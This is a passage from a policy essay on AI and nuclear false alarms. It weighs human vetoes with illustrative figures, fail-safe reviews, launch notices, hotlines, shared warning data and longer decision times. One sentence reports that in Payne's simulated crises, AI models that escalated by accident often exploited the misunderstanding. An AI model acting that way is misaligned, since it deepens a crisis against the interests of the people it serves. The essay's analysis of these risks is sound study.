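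Leaders also make mistakes when no AI is involved. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* describes how bias and emotion can distort leaders' judgment and make escalation more likely. In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, Keating (2026) writes that people who call for a human in the loop presumably have someone like Stanislav Petrov in mind. He gives the false report about the Chinese ship in 2026 as a counterexample, because people were involved at every step and aircraft still took off.

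These are mostly arguments and single cases, which cannot show how often a person would catch a false alarm. A European Leadership Network workshop (2026) came closer to the conditions of a real decision. Military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers worked through a simulated nuclear crisis with uncertain information and AI-generated inputs. The organisers wanted participants to think about how machine outputs affect judgment under stress and did not aim to evaluate a particular model's accuracy.

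The following example uses invented numbers and the hypothetical sensor from the first section to show what the value of a veto depends on. Suppose that an officer who checks an alarm properly rejects 90% of the false ones but also 5% of the real ones. One officer checks every alarm. Another has come to trust the machine, checks only half the alarms and approves the rest unread. The table gives the total loss over a million periods, counting the less serious error as 1 and the more serious one as 10.

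| Situation | No human check | Officer checks every alarm | Officer checks half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime, missed attack ten times as bad | 100 | 11 | 55 |
| Crisis, missed attack ten times as bad | 200 | 600 | 400 |
| Crisis, false alarm ten times as bad | 1,010 | 160 | 580 |

In peacetime nearly every alarm is false, so the careful officer prevents about nine-tenths of the loss. Automation bias halves that benefit. In a crisis, again assuming a prior of one attack per thousand periods, most alarms are real. The officer wrongly rejects 5% of the real alarms, which can do more harm than the false alarms would have done.

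The value of the veto in a crisis therefore depends on which error is worse. For a country whose submarines would survive an attack, launching on a false alarm is almost certainly much worse than waiting, so the third row applies. The second row describes a country that expects to lose its whole force, and its leaders might be tempted to remove the officer. This is another reason to prefer forces that can survive an attack, because they let the officer be cautious without risking the loss of the whole force.

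The numbers also hold only if the officer has something to check the alarm against. An officer whose only information comes from the software that raised the alarm would catch far fewer than 90% of its errors. A human veto protects best when the officer has direct sensor data, a telephone and a few minutes to use them.

Human involvement also slows decisions, which may be an advantage. A panelist at a roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) argued that delay in responding to a possible escalation can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels is slower and more restrained. The Federation notes that this argument conflicts directly with the Pentagon's view of AI adoption as a race. However, a slow human veto is of little use if missiles really are incoming and the plan requires a launch before they land.

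Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations if there are no defined limits on which decisions belong to people. He also thinks experts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war. This is a fair criticism of much of the debate, because a general warning about loss of control gives a commander little idea of what to check.

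In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Nobel laureates also call for a "two-person rule", which would involve at least two individuals in any decision to use nuclear force. The rule would help more against a leader who is ill, panicking or deceived by a fake video on a private phone than against bad data. If two people each catch 90% of false alarms independently, only 1% get past both. But if 5% of false alarms are so realistic that nobody could recognise them on the display, at least 5% get through however many people look at it, so the second person needs a different source of data.

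### What a fail-safe review examines

A fail-safe review could show whether such a second source exists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, defines these reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic. A government commissions one to make its nuclear weapons and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

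In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for a new generation of fail-safe reviews that cover AI, in every country with nuclear weapons. Its paper *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that keeping a human in the loop is important but not sufficient. AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, so it could shape how leaders detect threats and interpret warnings even if it never enters the launch system. It may also speed up events so much that people have to rely on it to keep up.

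According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, earlier reviews may have relied on three assumptions that no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that engineers can adequately test the technology. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 suggest that the first and third were already doubtful for ordinary computers. Machine learning makes them harder to defend because nobody writes the rules the software follows.

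A useful review would have to cover more than the nuclear command system. In the case of the Chinese ship, a reviewer who looked only at launch procedures would have found nothing wrong, because the error started with one analyst and a chatbot. Reviewers would need to trace information from the sensor or document to the president and ask at each step whether AI had changed it, what would happen if it were false, and who could still see the original. They might find, for example, that two apparently separate assessments came from the same model.

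The Federation of American Scientists roundtable brought together more than 60 people from government, industry and research. Participants identified eight areas in which AI could enter the nuclear enterprise, from weapons research and maintenance to warning, planning and the direction of forces. They saw little danger in some research uses and potentially extreme danger in decision support. Lin (2025) draws a similar distinction in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, and includes predictive maintenance and operational planning among the areas where AI can improve efficiency.

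The policy options that followed include a special testing regime for nuclear uses of AI. It would cover deliberate attempts to make a system fail, as well as how people and AI perform together, because even a good classifier can make a warning team perform worse if the team stops checking. The federation also warns of "function creep", in which a tool moves into more sensitive work than its designers intended. For instance, a maintenance program might predict which radars are about to break down. If warning officers started using it to decide which radar to believe, it would become part of the warning system without anyone having tested it for that purpose.

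Reviews also go out of date. Suppose a country reviews its systems every five years but updates its warning software every three months. If each update has a 1% chance of introducing a serious flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw among the 20 updates between reviews is about 18%. Software that changes this often needs a rule requiring a smaller review after any important update, in addition to the periodic review.

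Expertise may be the hardest thing for a review team to find. The Nuclear Threat Initiative writes that the people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. Roundtable participants described the same gap. A team would need both kinds of people, and each would need access to secrets that governments and companies normally keep from one another.

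Secrecy limits how much a review can reassure other countries. A list of the ways a warning system could fail would be very useful to an attacker, so no government will publish one in full. Citizens and rivals then have to trust that the review was independent and that someone fixed the faults. The reviews are still worth doing, because a government has its own reasons to avoid launching by mistake and can act on the findings without persuading anyone else. States could also tell each other which questions their reviews covered without revealing the answers.

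### Notices, hotlines and shared data

Some false alarms can only be resolved with information from the other side. The simplest measure is to announce missile launches in advance, so that a test does not look like an attack. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks this may be putting the world in an unfamiliar situation again. Launch notices are easy to give and reveal little, so the two countries have good reason to keep exchanging them whether or not they agree on a new treaty.

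A launch notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the radar, and Norway's did not in 1995. Notices would not have helped with the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, because there were no launches to announce. An attacker might also announce a test to disguise a first missile, although a notice for one rocket from one place would not account for a second.

A hotline can help when warning systems show a launch that did not happen, because an officer or a leader can ask the other side directly. But an attacker would also deny having launched anything. If a guilty rival is as likely to deny it as an innocent one, then by Bayes' rule the denial should not change the estimated probability of an attack. Information that is hard to fake is more useful than a denial. The United States and Russia planned a joint centre for warning data based on this idea, but never built it.

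Suppose an alarm in a crisis has a 91% chance of being real, as in the earlier example, and the rival then shares its own live sensor data, which show no launch. If an innocent rival could always provide such data and an attacker could fake them convincingly only one time in ten, the chance that the alarm is real falls to about 50%, which is still too high for leaders to ignore. Shared data would help more in peacetime, when an alarm is unlikely to be real and the main task is to find a harmless explanation quickly.

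A joint centre would also have drawbacks. Each side would learn something about what the other's sensors can and can't detect, and a forger would have a new place to insert false data. The forger's job would be harder if each side kept its own sensors and used the shared data only as a further check.

One country could use the new US-China channel for AI incidents to warn the other that its own software had malfunctioned or that someone had stolen or forged something. This could defuse a catalytic crisis, and a private line that both governments can authenticate is much less vulnerable to deepfakes than a video on social media. The Federation of American Scientists also mentions CATALINK, a concept for more resilient crisis communications. In Payne's simulated crises, models that escalated by accident often exploited the misunderstanding, so it is important for the people who would have to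 send an explanation to practise doing so.

States could also promise not to attack each other's nuclear command and warning systems, including by computer intrusion. Such a promise would directly address forged warnings, but it would be very hard to verify because an intruder who only reads messages needs much the same access as one who plans to alter them. Warning systems that also serve conventional forces would be tempting targets in a conventional war. The promise might still have some effect before a war if it made political leaders ask whether an intelligence operation was worth the risk of looking like preparation for a first strike.

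### More time to decide

All these checks take time, and the deadline comes largely from the plan to launch before impact. In their declaration, the laureates therefore ask nuclear-armed states to allow more time to judge whether information is reliable. Faster sensors can add a minute or two, but giving up the option of launching on warning would add much more. In Blair's timetable, a president willing to wait for the first warheads to land would gain at least ten minutes, and the absence of explosions would reveal a false alarm.

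A government could do this by changing only its plans, or it could also change the weapons so that crews need hours to make them ready. Physical changes would protect against a leader who abandons the plan in a panic. They could also be dangerous in a crisis, because each side might rush to make its missiles ready again and take the other's preparations as a sign of attack. Changing only the plans avoids that race, but an opponent cannot verify a plan.

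Deterrence is the main objection, which is why Chambers and colleagues wanted to keep the option. The objection has less force for a country whose submarines could still retaliate. In the long run, AI could weaken that reply by making submarines easier to find, and participants in ChinaTalk's discussion considered whether future systems might do so. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that a state which fears AI could find its hidden weapons may feel pressure to use them before it loses them.

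Some governments might also see an advantage in being unclear about automation. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* summarises a 2026 article in which Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a state could falsely claim to have an automated launch system, because the possibility might make an opponent back down. Outsiders cannot disprove that bluff or confirm a promise of human control. Vaddi says countries closely guard how they are bringing AI into their militaries.

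Verification is less of an obstacle for measures that help a country regardless of what its rivals do. The United States would be less likely to start a war by mistake if its officers could see the original sensor data and its president had time to wait for the radar data, even if Russia and China changed nothing. Launch notices and hotlines need a partner, but they can work with one that isn't trustworthy in everything, as long as it also wants to avoid an accidental war. So far, governments have mostly made promises about how their own software works, which are the hardest kind for other countries to rely on.
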